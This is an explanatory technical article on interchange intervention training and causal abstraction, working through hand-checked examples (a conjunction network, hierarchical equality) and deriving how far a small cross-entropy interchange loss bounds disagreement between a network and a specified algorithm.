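# What a Low Interchange Intervention Loss Shows About Causal Abstraction

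## What is an interchange intervention, and how does it become a training loss?

Interchange intervention training (IIT) trains a neural network to compute its answers using an algorithm that a researcher has specified in advance. Ordinary supervised training constrains only the network's outputs, and many different internal computations can produce the same outputs. IIT adds a loss term that depends on the network's internal activations. It copies some of these activations from the network's run on one input into its run on another, and penalises any difference between the resulting output and the algorithm's output after the corresponding swap. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu et al., 2022) introduced the method and tested it on vision, grid-world navigation and language inference tasks.

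The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of which algorithms networks run internally. Its theory comes from causal abstraction, a body of work on when a simple causal description is true of a complicated system. Unlike most training tricks, IIT comes with a theorem. If the penalty is zero over every pair of inputs, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network (roughly, a correct simplified account of how the network works inside). Real training covers only a sample of pairs and ends with a penalty above zero, which leaves open how much of the theorem's conclusion still holds.

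Interchange intervention training has had modest practical use so far. *INTERPBENCH* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) used a stricter variant to build small transformers with known internal circuits for testing interpretability tools. According to *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025), no state-of-the-art model as of 2025 had an architecture or a loss designed around interpretability.

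### Causal models, and why a network is one

A causal model has variables, each with a range of possible values and a mechanism, which is a function that computes the variable's value from the values of other variables (its parents). Variables without parents are inputs, variables that no other variable depends on are outputs, and the rest are intermediate. An intervention replaces a variable's mechanism with a constant. The variable then has that value whatever its parents' values are, and the variables downstream are computed using the new value.

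Geiger's tutorial notebook *Intro to Distributed Alignment Search (DAS)* uses a task called hierarchical equality. The input is four objects in two pairs. The correct output is True if both pairs match or both pairs mismatch, and False otherwise. The obvious algorithm has two intermediate variables, *Left* and *Right*, which are True when the left and right pairs match, respectively. The output is True when *Left* and *Right* have the same value. On the input BBCD, *Left* is True and *Right* is False, so the output is False. Forcing *Left* to False changes the output to True, even though the input still begins with two Bs.

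A neural network fits the same definition. Its variables are its activations, the mechanism of each unit is a weighted sum of earlier units followed by a fixed function, and an intervention means overwriting an activation in the middle of a run. Networks are much easier to intervene on than the systems causal theorists usually worry about, such as weather, brains or economies. Nobody can set a small-scale variable in those systems to an exact value and watch what happens, but the 2025 paper by Geiger and colleagues points out that we can do this in a network with perfect precision.

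The two causal models to compare are the algorithm, which is the high-level model, and the network, which is the low-level model. An alignment connects them. It assigns each high-level variable a set of activations, called its site, and a function, called its reading, that maps the site's values to the variable's values. No activation belongs to more than one site, and some may belong to none.

Geiger builds a network for hierarchical equality by hand, which makes its alignment easy to see. Each object is a vector of two numbers. If the left pair's vectors are a and b, four units in the first layer hold the positive parts of a − b and b − a, so all four are zero exactly when the left pair matches. Those four units are the site for *Left*, where all zeros means True and anything else means False. Four more units do the same for *Right*.

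In a trained network, nobody knows beforehand how to read the site's values as values of the high-level variable. We can derive this reading by running each input through both models and matching the site's value to the variable's value on that input. If two inputs produce the same value at the site but different values of the variable, Geiger and colleagues note that the abstraction doesn't hold under that alignment. The method also gives no reading for site values that no input produces.

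### Swapping activations between two inputs

An interchange intervention needs two inputs. The base is the input being processed, and the source is the input that supplies a replacement value. Run the model on the source and record the value at the site. Then run it on the base, overwrite the site with the recorded value, and let the rest of the computation finish. In symbols, for a model $M$, base $b$, source $s$ and set of variables $V$,

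$$\mathrm{IntInv}(M, b, s, V)$$

stands for the output of $M$ on $b$ when $V$ has the value it takes on $s$. If base and source are the same input, the swap changes nothing and the result is the ordinary output.

The definition applies to both the algorithm and the network, so their outputs can be compared. With BBCD as the base and ABCC as the source, intervening on *Left* sets it to its source value, which is False because A and B differ. *Right* is also False in the base run, so the algorithm outputs True. In the handcrafted network, the same intervention copies four activations from the ABCC run into the BBCD run. If those units play the role of *Left*, the network should also output True. It does, and Geiger found that the network and the algorithm agreed on all 2,048 interventions he sampled.

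Many interpretability researchers call this operation activation patching. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) illustrate it in *pyvene*, a software library for such experiments, using the language model GPT-2 with "The capital of Spain is" as the base and "The capital of Italy is" as the source. If the swapped activations encode which country the prompt names, the completion should change from Madrid to Rome. Papers differ in which input they call the base. In *CAuSE* (2025), which trains with an IIT loss to produce explanations of image-and-text classifiers, the "base" supplies the frozen activation and the "source" is the input being processed.

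An ordinary intervention may set a unit to any value. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) treats interchange interventions as the special case that uses only values arising in the model itself. This keeps each site within its normal range, but the network as a whole may not be in a normal state, because the site now reflects one input while the activations around it reflect another, and there may be no single input that would produce the combination.

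A joint intervention swaps several sites at once, with a separate source for each. For hierarchical equality, it could take *Left* from one input and *Right* from another, with a third input as the base.

### The loss and the accuracy

To get a training objective, Geiger and colleagues in 2022 took the algorithm's output after a swap as the correct label for the network's output after the corresponding swap. For a high-level model $H$ with one intermediate variable $V$, and a network $N_\theta$ with weights $\theta$, the loss is

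$$\sum_{b,\,s} \mathrm{Loss}\Big(\mathrm{IntInv}(H, b, s, V),\ \mathrm{IntInv}(N_\theta, b, s, \Pi(V))\Big)$$

where $\Pi(V)$ is the site for $V$ and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of inputs. Loss is any standard penalty for a wrong prediction, usually cross-entropy, which shrinks as the network puts more probability on the right label. Dividing the sum by the number of pairs gives the average interchange loss, and the two are zero under the same conditions.

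Each training step draws a base input and a source input, then runs the algorithm with the swap to get the target label. It runs the network on the source, keeps the activations at the site, and runs the network on the base with those activations pasted in. The loss compares the resulting output with the target. Gradients reach the weights below the site through both the source run, which produced the pasted activations, and the base run, which produced the activations that were not replaced.

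When the algorithm has several intermediate variables, the 2022 experiments use a separate loss term for each one and fold the others into the downstream mechanisms. They also keep the usual task loss. In the language inference experiments, the task loss and the interchange intervention loss each have a weight of 1. Gupta and colleagues likewise keep a separate term for the network's behaviour without interventions.

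For measuring the result there is a simpler quantity, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of interventions on which the two models agree:

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|X|^2}\sum_{b,\,s \in X} \mathbb{1}\Big[\mathrm{IntInv}(H, b, s, V) = \kappa\big(\mathrm{IntInv}(N_\theta, b, s, \Pi(V))\big)\Big]$$

Here $X$ is the set of all inputs, the indicator $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the equation inside it is true and 0 otherwise, and $\kappa$ turns the network's raw scores into an answer, typically by picking the class with the highest score. The loss uses the raw scores directly, without $\kappa$, so a network can pick the right class every time, for an IIA of 100%, and still have a positive loss because it isn't fully confident.

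This formula weights all pairs equally. The 2025 paper by Geiger and colleagues defines IIA more generally, as an expected value over interventions drawn from a probability distribution that the experimenter chooses. Under that definition, an IIA figure means little unless you know the distribution.

### A conjunction network, worked by hand

The 2022 paper contains an example small enough to check completely by hand. The task is logical conjunction, which means outputting True exactly when two truth values, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are both True. The algorithm copies $x_1$ into an intermediate variable $V_1$ and $x_2$ into another, $V_2$, then outputs their conjunction, $V_1 \wedge V_2$.

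The network codes True as 1 and False as 0, and has two hidden units with weights $W_1 = [0.45, 0.05]$ and $W_2 = [0.05, 0.5]$:

$$h_1 = 0.45\,x_1 + 0.05\,x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.05\,x_1 + 0.5\,x_2$$

The output weights are $[1, 1]$ and the bias is $-1$, so the score is $h_1 + h_2 - 1$, and the network outputs True when the score is above zero. The alignment pairs $V_1$ with $h_1$ and $V_2$ with $h_2$. Without any intervention, the network is right on all four inputs:

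| Input $(x_1, x_2)$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Score | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (T, T) | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.05 | True |
| (T, F) | 0.45 | 0.05 | −0.50 | False |
| (F, T) | 0.05 | 0.50 | −0.45 | False |
| (F, F) | 0.00 | 0.00 | −1.00 | False |

Four inputs make 16 ordered pairs of base and source, and with two variables to intervene on there are 32 interventions. Consider those on $V_1$. The algorithm takes $x_1$ from the source and $x_2$ from the base, so it outputs True only if both of those are True, which happens for four of the 16 pairs. The network's score is $h_1$ from the source plus $h_2$ from the base, minus 1:

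| Source | Base | Score | Network | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (T, T) | (T, T) | 0.50 + 0.55 − 1 = 0.05 | True | True |
| (T, T) | (F, T) | 0.50 + 0.50 − 1 = 0 | False | True |
| (T, F) | (T, T) | 0.45 + 0.55 − 1 = 0 | False | True |
| (T, F) | (F, T) | 0.45 + 0.50 − 1 = −0.05 | False | True |

On the other 12 pairs, the algorithm and the network both output False, and the network's score is never above −0.40. Interventions on $V_1$ therefore fail three times in total. Interventions on $V_2$ swap the roles of base and source and give the same sums, so they also fail three times. Six of the 32 interventions fail, so the IIA is 26/32, or 81.25%, the figure that Geiger and colleagues report.

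Four of the six failures are exact ties at zero, which count as False because only a score above zero counts as True. If ties counted as True, only two interventions would fail and the IIA would be 93.75% with the same weights. Exact ties are presumably rare in a large network, but near-ties may not be, and IIA doesn't measure how close each score is to the threshold.

The 81.25% is also less impressive than it sounds, because a network that always output False would score 75%. The algorithm outputs True in only eight of the 32 cases, and the network agrees with it in just two of those. In both, base and source are the same input (T, T), so the swap changes nothing. The network's six failures are the remaining True cases, where base and source differ and it outputs False.

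The weights show why. On the input (T, T) the score is above zero because four contributions add up to 1.05: the main weights 0.45 and 0.5, and the two stray weights of 0.05 by which each hidden unit picks up the other unit's input. The main weights alone come to 0.95, which is short of the threshold. So $h_1$ is not a clean copy of $x_1$; it carries a trace of $x_2$ as well, and the correct answer on (T, T) depends on that trace. Take $h_1$ from the source (T, F), where $x_2$ is False, and the trace is gone. No test on ordinary inputs could reveal this, since the network passes all of them. (One training update on a failing pair is enough to bring the IIA to 100%, although the loss stays above zero.)

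### The sum over all pairs, and the pairs in training

With four inputs, we can check every pair. But the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of inputs, so computing the full sum is infeasible for images or sentences. Geiger and colleagues acknowledge that they often estimate IIA from randomly sampled pairs for this reason, and training has the same problem. Their training set for a language inference task had 500,000 examples, which makes 250 billion ordered pairs. They drew 50,000 bases with 20 sources each and reused the same million pairs in every epoch. Training therefore covered one in 250,000 of the possible pairs, from a training set that contains only some of the inputs the task allows.

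Later work also uses samples. The 2022 formula sums the loss over all inputs, but Gupta and colleagues sum it over pairs from a dataset, and they train on 20,000 to 120,000 randomly sampled inputs, depending on the task. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) reports IIA for GPT-2 measured on 200 prompt pairs for each of three random seeds. Training reduces an estimate of the full sum that the theorem is about.

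## What does exact causal abstraction demand of a network?

An algorithm is an exact causal abstraction of a network when interventions on the network have the same effects as the matching interventions on the algorithm. A single intervention with the wrong effect rules out exact abstraction. Approximate abstraction is a graded version that allows for imperfect matches. Researchers have defined exact abstraction at several strengths, and the interchange tests they run on networks cover less than the strongest definition requires.

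### Exact transformation

The loosest version is exact transformation, which Rubenstein and colleagues proposed in 2017. It uses two maps. The map $\tau$ turns a state of the network (a value for every activation) into a state of the algorithm (a value for every high-level variable), and $\omega$ turns interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm.

There are now two routes from a network intervention to a state of the algorithm. We can intervene and then translate, which means running the network under the intervention and applying $\tau$ to the state it ends up in. Or we can translate and then intervene, which means using $\omega$ to find the matching intervention and running the algorithm under that. If both routes give the same state for every intervention that $\omega$ covers, the algorithm is an exact transformation of the network. The 2025 paper by Geiger and colleagues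 writes the condition as

$$\tau\big(\mathrm{Solve}(L_i)\big) = \mathrm{Solve}\big(H_{\omega(i)}\big)$$

where $L_i$ is the network under intervention $i$, $H_{\omega(i)}$ is the algorithm under the translated intervention, and Solve gives the resulting values of all the variables. The map $\omega$ must also respect order. If one intervention fixes everything that another fixes and more besides, the same has to be true of their translations.

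*Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) illustrates this with a vote. The low-level model has 99 voters and two advertisements that a campaign may run. The high-level model keeps the advertisements but replaces the individual votes with the totals of three groups of 33, and the overall count with the winning side. Running an advertisement has a clear high-level counterpart, so the two routes can agree. But no setting of a group's total corresponds to forcing voter 3 to vote yes, and the example works only because it excludes such interventions.

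But if we can rule interventions out, we can also make the relation trivial. Beckers and Halpern point out that two unrelated models are exact transformations of each other if we permit no interventions on either and consider a single background condition for each. In each direction, $\tau$ can send every state of one model to the one state that the other reaches.

Their next example has two binary variables, $X_1$ and $X_2$. In one model $X_2$ copies $X_1$, and in the other the two are independent. Suppose the only interventions allowed are setting $X_1$ in the copying model and setting both variables to the same value in the independent one. If $\omega$ matches these interventions, the models are again exact transformations of each other, although only one has a causal link between its variables. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) gives a similar case, in which the transformation remains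 exact after a causal link is deleted from the high-level model. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) calls exact transformation "arguably too flexible", which seems fair.

### Constructive abstraction

In the copying example, the problem comes from choosing $\omega$ separately from $\tau$. Constructive abstraction prevents this by building both maps from the alignment's sites and readings.

In the 2025 version by Geiger and colleagues, every site must contain at least one activation, and its reading must be able to produce every value of the corresponding variable. The map $\tau$ translates a state by applying all the readings to it. The map $\omega$ translates an intervention that sets whole sites by setting each corresponding variable to the reading of its site's new value. Interventions on part of a site, or on activations outside every site, have no translation, and the definition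 places no condition on them. The algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network if it is an exact transformation under these two maps.

The experimenter therefore chooses the sites and the readings, and these determine the rest of the abstraction. Beckers and Halpern also require every possible intervention on the algorithm to have a counterpart in the low-level model, so nobody can get a positive result by leaving out interventions that don't fit.

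Geiger and colleagues show that any alignment amounts to three simplifications. We drop the activations that belong to no site, merge each site into a single variable, and then merge the values of that variable that the algorithm treats as the same. In the handcrafted hierarchical equality network, this means dropping the second hidden layer, merging four units into *Left* and four into *Right*, and reducing the many possible values of each site to True and False.

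The ban on overlapping sites rules out some reasonable abstractions. Beckers and Halpern give the example of a falling object, whose velocity, height and mass determine its kinetic and potential energy. Both energies depend on mass, so we can't divide the three quantities into a separate site for each energy. They conjectured that, under minor technical conditions, any abstraction in which every high-level intervention has a counterpart must also have separate sites. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) describes examples in which every high-level intervention has a counterpart but the sites overlap.

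Overlap is a practical problem because neural networks often spread several variables over the same units. Geiger and colleagues deal with it by rewriting the network in new coordinates before aligning it. In their toy example, two units store two truth values rotated by 20 degrees, so each unit carries a mixture of both. Undoing the rotation gives each truth value its own coordinate, and the alignment uses those coordinates as sites.

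### Hierarchical equality, counted in full

The 2025 paper's hierarchical equality example has three possible objects, a triangle, a square and a pentagon. In the base input (pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square), the left pair matches and the right pair doesn't, so the answer is False. In the source input (square, pentagon, triangle, triangle), the right pair matches. The intervention replaces the base's value at the site for *Right* with the source's value.

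On the first route, we run the network on the base while overwriting the four *Right* units with their values from the source, and read every site. The input sites still read pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square. *Left* reads True, *Right* now reads True, and the output reads True. On the second route, we translate the overwritten values into the intervention "set *Right* to True" and run the algorithm on the base with that intervention. *Left* is True, *Right* is True because we set it, and the output is True. The two routes agree on all seven variables: the four inputs, the two intermediate variables and the output.

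Exactness requires this agreement for every aligned intervention. With three choices for each of four objects, there are $3^4 = 81$ inputs. Swapping one site takes a base and a source, so there are $81^2 = 6{,}561$ interventions on *Left* and another 6,561 on *Right*. Swapping both sites takes a base and two sources, so there are $81^3 = 531{,}441$ double swaps. With the 81 plain runs, the total is 544,644, of which about 98% are double swaps.

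According to Geiger and colleagues, the handcrafted network satisfies the condition on all of them, and a short argument explains why it must. The left pair can be any of nine combinations of shapes. The three matching combinations all set the *Left* site to zeros, and the other six each produce a different pattern, so the site takes only seven values across all inputs. The same is true of *Right*. The two sites make up the entire first hidden layer, so any swap leaves that layer in one of $7 \times 7 = 49$ states.

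Each of the 49 states also arises on an ordinary input, because we can put any left pair next to any right pair. The network's output after a swap is therefore the same as its output on some ordinary input, and the algorithm's answer after the swap is its answer on that same input. If the network labels all 81 inputs correctly, its output must also be correct after every swap.

The argument depends on each site responding only to its own pair, and we can see from the handmade weights that each one does. Geiger and colleagues also train a network on the same task and report that looking at its weights gives no insight into whether it implements the algorithm.

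### Site values that no input produces

A reading derived by running inputs through both models covers only the values that some input produces. In the handcrafted network, those values are just seven points, although each of the site's four units can hold any non-negative number. Beckers and Halpern require a reading to cover every possible value of the site. Geiger and colleagues mention this difference in a footnote and say they allow incomplete readings for flexibility.

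The difference can change the verdict on a network. Recall the conjunction network, which had the right output on all four inputs but an IIA of only 81.25%. The 2022 paper by Geiger and colleagues applies one training update to it, after which the hidden units and the score are

$$h_1 = 0.5012\,x_1 + 0.05\,x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.05\,x_1 + 0.5512\,x_2$$

$$\text{score} = 1.0231\,h_1 + 1.0256\,h_2 - 0.9488$$

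Each hidden unit has four values, one per input. The score has the correct sign for all 16 combinations of $h_1$ and $h_2$ values, so the network passes every interchange intervention, including swaps of both units at once. Geiger and colleagues conclude that the algorithm is now a causal abstraction of the network.

If we set $h_1$ to 0, its value on the input (False, False), then $V_1$ reads as False. If we also set $h_2$ to 1, which no input produces because its highest value is 0.6012, the score is $1.0256 - 0.9488 = 0.0768$ and the network outputs True. The algorithm outputs False whenever $V_1$ is False, so the network's output is wrong whether we read $h_2 = 1$ as True or as False. Therefore, if $h_2$ may take any real value, the algorithm is not a constructive abstraction in Beckers and Halpern's sense under any complete reading.

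More training wouldn't fix this, because the score is a weighted sum of the hidden units. As long as the weight on $h_2$ isn't zero, an extreme enough value of $h_2$ can outweigh whatever $h_1$ contributes. The stricter definition therefore excludes a simple network that matches the algorithm on every real input and every mixture of real inputs.

Whether that counts against the network or against the definition depends on what we want the abstraction for. If we only want to explain how the network processes its inputs, a value of 1 at $h_2$ doesn't matter, because it never occurs. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* suggests that for neural networks it may be more natural to consider only values that arise in the model itself. But someone who plans to write new values into the network, rather than copy them from other inputs, can't rely on the algorithm to predict the result.

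### Variables between the input and the output

The definition compares every high-level variable after an intervention, as in the example with the shapes. IIA and the loss compare only the final output. This makes little difference for *Left* and *Right*, because their sites are in the same layer and swapping one can't disturb the other. It matters more when one intermediate variable depends on another.

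An algorithm can pass a single bit along a chain, with variable $A$ copying the input $x$, variable $B$ copying $A$, and the output copying $B$. A network might instead have units $a$ and $b$ that both copy $x$ directly, and output 1 when an odd number of $a$, $b$ and $x$ are 1, which a further layer of units can compute. Without any intervention, all three are equal, so the network outputs $x$, as the algorithm does.

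When we swap in the value of $a$ from a source, the units $b$ and $x$ still equal each other. Together they contribute either zero ones or two, so whether the total is odd depends only on $a$. The output is therefore the source's bit, which is also the algorithm's answer. Swapping $b$ works the same way. Each variable has four base-source pairs, and the network's output matches the algorithm's on all eight interventions, so the IIA is 100%.

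But the network doesn't contain the chain. In the algorithm, changing $A$ changes $B$. In the network, nothing connects $a$ to $b$, so after a swap at $a$ the unit $b$ still has the base's bit. Whenever base and source differ, $B$ has the wrong value, and a test that looks only at the output misses it. (Swapping both sites at once would also reveal the mismatch.)

In their 2022 paper, Geiger and colleagues state their condition for one intermediate variable at a time, after folding all the others into the remaining mechanisms, and they describe the result as constructive abstraction in Beckers and Halpern's sense. For the network above, the claim holds for both folded algorithms, "input, then $A$, then output" and "input, then $B$, then output". The full algorithm, with its arrow from $A$ to $B$, is not a constructive abstraction of the network, so two correct abstractions of the same network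 don't always combine into one.

Comparing the intermediate variables directly is also difficult. After a swap at an early site, a later site may take a value that no input produces, and a reading derived from inputs doesn't cover that value. The 2025 paper maps such values to a special symbol that is not a value of any high-level variable, so they count as mismatches. In a network with continuous activations, most swaps could cause these mismatches, even when the new value is very close to one that an input produces. A test that included intermediate variables would probably need a reading that extends to nearby values, and the experimenter would have to choose that reading.

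### Joint interventions and interchange abstraction

Constructive abstraction covers interventions on any combination of sites. An algorithm with $k$ intermediate variables has $2^k - 1$ non-empty combinations, and swapping one variable at a time covers $k$ of them. In the 2022 paper's vision task, the algorithm recognises four handwritten digits and uses one as a pointer to another. It has four intermediate variables, so single swaps cover four of the 15 combinations.

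The number of input combinations also grows, because each extra source multiplies it by the number of inputs. For hierarchical equality, one extra source raises the count from 6,561 to 531,441. For the language inference training set of 500,000 examples, it turns 250 billion pairs into $1.25 \times 10^{17}$ triples.

Robin Lorenz and Sean Tull, in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, define an exact relation that keeps joint interventions but drops the values that no input produces. They call it interchange abstraction. Choose any separate sets of non-input variables $S_1, \dots, S_n$ in the algorithm, a base $b$, and a source $s_j$ for each set. Write $\pi(S_j)$ for the sites of the variables in $S_j$, and let IntInv now stand for the values of all the variables under comparison, instead of only the final output. The condition is

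$$\tau\big(\mathrm{IntInv}(L, b, (s_1, \dots, s_n), (\pi(S_1), \dots, \pi(S_n)))\big) = \mathrm{IntInv}\big(H, \tau(b), (\tau(s_1), \dots, \tau(s_n)), (S_1, \dots, S_n)\big)$$

On the left, we swap the sites in the network and then read the result. On the right, we read the base and sources first, and then swap the variables in the algorithm. The two sides must agree for every choice of sets, base and sources.

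Lorenz and Tull justify the definition on practical grounds, since an experimenter may be unable to check a site on arbitrary values but can check it on values that the network produces. They state that interchange abstraction is constructive abstraction restricted to cases where the values in each group of sites all come from a single input. Different groups may use different inputs, so the full combination may be one that no single input produces.

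After its training update, the conjunction network satisfies this condition if we read, say, any value above 0.3 as True. The network fails only on values like $h_2 = 1$, which interchange abstraction leaves out.

Geiger and colleagues use the word "constructive" for a condition of a different strength than Lorenz and Tull do. They call the hierarchical equality algorithm a constructive abstraction of their handcrafted network using a reading derived from inputs, and all 544,644 of their interventions are plain runs or interchange interventions. In Lorenz and Tull's terms, this is evidence for interchange abstraction.

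### The claims in order of strength

| Claim | Interventions on the network | What must agree | A case that meets this claim but not the next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same behaviour | None | Final output | The conjunction network before its training update |
| Single-variable interchange agreement | One site at a time, with values from real inputs | Final output | The network with two copies of $x$ and no link between them |
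| Joint interchange agreement | Any combination of sites, with values from real inputs | Final output | The conjunction network after its training update |
| Constructive abstraction (with complete readings) | Any combination of sites, with any values | Every high-level variable | |

Each claim implies all those above it. Constructive abstraction covers every possible value, including those that inputs produce. Joint agreement includes swaps of a single site. Single-variable agreement includes swaps in which the base and source are the same input. These swaps change nothing, so they test ordinary behaviour. If an algorithm has only one intermediate variable, single-variable and joint agreement are the same claim.

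Interchange abstraction belongs between the last two rows. It uses the same interventions as joint interchange agreement but compares every variable, so it can fail even when all the outputs match. This happens, for instance, when an intermediate variable has the wrong value on a base where the output doesn't depend on that variable. Lorenz and Tull also define mechanism-level abstraction, which is stronger than constructive abstraction and matches the models' individual mechanisms as well as their responses to interventions.

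## What does a loss of zero prove, and what does a small one?

If the interchange loss is zero over every pair of inputs, the network's output matches the algorithm's on every swap included in the loss. This is the theorem behind interchange intervention training. A trained network doesn't quite meet the condition, because cross-entropy, the usual loss function, can't reach zero. But a small cross-entropy loss limits how many swaps can give the wrong output, and a small enough one rules out wrong outputs. With some other loss functions, a small loss doesn't limit the number of wrong outputs.

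### The proof

Geiger and colleagues prove the theorem in an appendix to their 2022 paper. They suppose that the interchange loss for a high-level variable $V$, summed over every base $b$ and source $s$, is zero. No term is negative, so no term can cancel another, and each one must be zero. They also assume that a loss of zero means a correct answer. In symbols, $\mathrm{Loss}(x, y) = 0$ implies $x = \kappa(y)$, where $\kappa(y)$ is the network's answer. Applying this to each term gives

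$$\mathrm{IntInv}(H, b, s, V) = \kappa\big(\mathrm{IntInv}(N_\theta, b, s, \Pi(V))\big) \quad \text{for all } b, s$$

which is the 2022 paper's definition of causal abstraction.

The argument fails if we drop any of its assumptions. Some losses, such as the negative logarithm of a probability density, can go below zero, so their terms could cancel and add up to zero. Other losses can be zero on a wrong answer. The perceptron loss, for example, is how far a score is on the wrong side of zero, and it is zero otherwise. If every weight in the conjunction network is zero, every score is zero and so is the perceptron loss. But a score of zero counts as False, so the network is wrong on the eight swaps out of 32 where the algorithm outputs True.

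The sum also has to include every pair, since the proof puts no constraint on a pair that is left out. Zero loss on a sample proves agreement on that sample, and extending that result to other pairs requires a statistical argument.

The proof doesn't depend on how neural networks work or on which interventions are in the sum. Zero loss proves agreement on exactly the interventions we include. This makes the theorem easy to extend, but it also means that all the difficulty is in meeting its conditions.

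### One variable at a time

The theorem's conclusion is about the reduced algorithm, which keeps $V$ and folds every other intermediate variable into the remaining mechanisms. The 2022 vision task uses four handwritten digits, with the top-left digit as the pointer. Each digit's variable has its own loss and its own reduced algorithm. If all four losses are zero, the theorem gives four separate conclusions, and none of them covers a swap at two sites at once.

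The theorem also doesn't include a reading, meaning a map from activations to high-level values. *PLOT* (2026), which proposes a method for finding sites, likewise distinguishes such a map from a rule for swapping activations. It adds that high IIA supports a proposed match on the tested pairs but doesn't by itself establish exact or constructive abstraction.

Zero loss does imply part of a reading, though. If two sources produce the same value at the site, pasting in the value from either source gives the same network output on every base. If the loss is zero, the algorithm's outputs for the two sources must also be equal on every base. So whenever two values of $V$ lead to different outputs on at least one base, the site must have different values for them.

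In the vision task, the top-left digit is a pointer that selects one of the other three digits. A pointer from 0 to 3 selects the top-right digit, 4 to 6 selects the bottom-left, and 7 to 9 selects the bottom-right. A network could store only which of these three groups the pointer belongs to and still have zero loss for the top-left variable. The loss would then prove only that the site distinguishes the three groups, not all ten values of the variable.

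Geiger and colleagues also train on swaps between different positions, which they call typed interchange interventions. One of these copies the value at the source's top-left site into the base's top-right site. If the base's pointer selects the top-right digit, the correct output is the source's top-left digit, which a network that stored only the group couldn't produce. Zero loss on the typed swaps would therefore prove that the top-left site distinguishes all ten digits.

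### Perfect accuracy with a positive loss

The converse of the theorem is false, because a network can agree with the algorithm on every swap while its loss is well above zero. Geiger and colleagues give the conjunction network after its training update as an example. They call this a desirable property of the method, since they don't expect training to minimise the loss in general.

The loss isn't reported, but we can calculate it from the printed weights. Cross-entropy is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives to the correct answer. With two possible answers, the probability of True is $1/(1 + e^{-z})$ for a score of $z$. The printed weights match the result of one gradient step of size 0.1 on the network's worst failure, where $h_1$ comes from the input (True, False) and $h_2$ from (False, True). The step lowers the loss on that swap from 0.718 to 0.631 but raises the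 average loss over all 32 swaps from 0.497 to 0.502.

The update raises the network's score on every swap, so the average loss falls from 0.693 to 0.607 when the correct output is True and rises from 0.432 to 0.467 when it is False. There are three times as many False swaps as True ones, so the overall average rises. But the IIA still reaches 100%, because the score crosses the threshold on every failing True swap and on no False swap.

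Much of the remaining loss comes from low confidence. On the closest True swap, the updated network gives the correct answer a probability of only 53%. We can make it more confident by multiplying its output weights and bias by 20. This multiplies every score by 20 and changes none of the answers, but it has a large effect on the loss:

| Conjunction network | IIA | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 81.25% | 0.497 |
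| After the update | 100% | 0.502 |
| Before the update, scores multiplied by 20 | 81.25% | 0.188 |
| After the update, scores multiplied by 20 | 100% | 0.009 |

At the original scale, the network with perfect IIA has the higher loss. At the larger scale, its loss is about a twentieth of the other network's. So a moderate loss can come from wrong answers or from correct answers with low confidence, and we can't tell which from the average alone.

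### How a small loss limits the errors

Cross-entropy is zero only if the network gives the correct answer a probability of exactly 1, which no finite scores can do. Read literally, then, the theorem never applies to a network trained with cross-entropy, and the vision and navigation experiments in the 2022 paper both used it. (Software may round a tiny loss down to zero, but this is harmless because a wrong answer always has a large loss.)

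Some losses do reach zero, such as the hinge loss, which is zero once a score is on the correct side of the threshold by at least 1. If we multiply the updated conjunction network's scores by 8, the scores for all 32 swaps meet this condition, so the loss is zero and the theorem applies as stated.

For cross-entropy, finite networks can meet a weaker condition. The following bound is our own derivation, not Geiger and colleagues'.

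Suppose the network picks a wrong answer by choosing the class with the highest probability. The wrong class has a probability at least as high as the correct one, and together they can't exceed 1. The correct class therefore has a probability of at most one half, and the loss on that swap is at least

$$-\ln \tfrac{1}{2} = \ln 2 \approx 0.693$$

This is true for any number of classes, and also if we count ties as errors. Now let $e$ be the share of swaps with a wrong answer and $L$ the average loss over the same swaps. The wrong answers alone contribute at least $e \ln 2$ to the average, and the other swaps can't contribute less than zero, so

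$$e \leq \frac{L}{\ln 2}$$

An average loss of 0.01 means that at most 1.44% of the swaps give a wrong answer, so the IIA is at least 98.56%. At an average loss of 0.1, up to 14.4% of the answers could be wrong, and at 0.693 or above, all of them could be.

We can get a proof of exact agreement in the same way. With $N$ equally weighted swaps, a single error would add at least $\ln 2 / N$ to the average. So if

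$$L < \frac{\ln 2}{N}$$

there are no errors. For the conjunction network, $N$ is 32 and the threshold is 0.0217. The updated network's loss of 0.502 is far above this, so its loss can't prove the agreement it actually has. After we multiply its scores by 20, the loss of 0.009 does prove it.

The condition is simpler if we sum the loss over pairs, as the 2022 formula does, instead of averaging it. The total then has to be below $\ln 2$ (about 0.693), however many pairs there are. For cross-entropy, the theorem's conclusion therefore still holds if we replace its requirement of zero loss with this bound.

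On larger tasks, this requires a very small average loss. Hierarchical equality has 13,122 single-site swaps, so the average has to be below about 0.00005. For the 250 billion pairs in the language inference training set, it would have to be below about $3 \times 10^{-12}$. A two-answer network could reach that average if every score were on the correct side of the threshold by about 27, which is possible. Calculating the loss on 250 billion pairs would be harder.

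The bound can also be very loose. Before its update, the conjunction network has a loss of 0.497, so the bound allows up to 72% of its answers to be wrong, but only 18.75% are. With more than two classes, a correct answer can have a higher loss than a wrong one. If three classes have probabilities of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, and the first is correct, the network answers correctly but has a loss of 1.08.

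Anyone who can calculate the loss on a swap can also check whether its answer is correct, so counting the errors is better than bounding them. The bound is mainly useful for reading a paper or training log that gives only the average loss. It applies to the swaps included in that average, which are usually a sample of the possible swaps.

### "Minimized" and "zero"

Geiger and colleagues state in the abstract of their 2021 preprint that the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network "when its loss is minimized". The published abstract instead requires a loss of zero. The paper's appendix is titled "Minimized Loss Entails Causal Abstraction", but the claim below that title requires a loss of zero.

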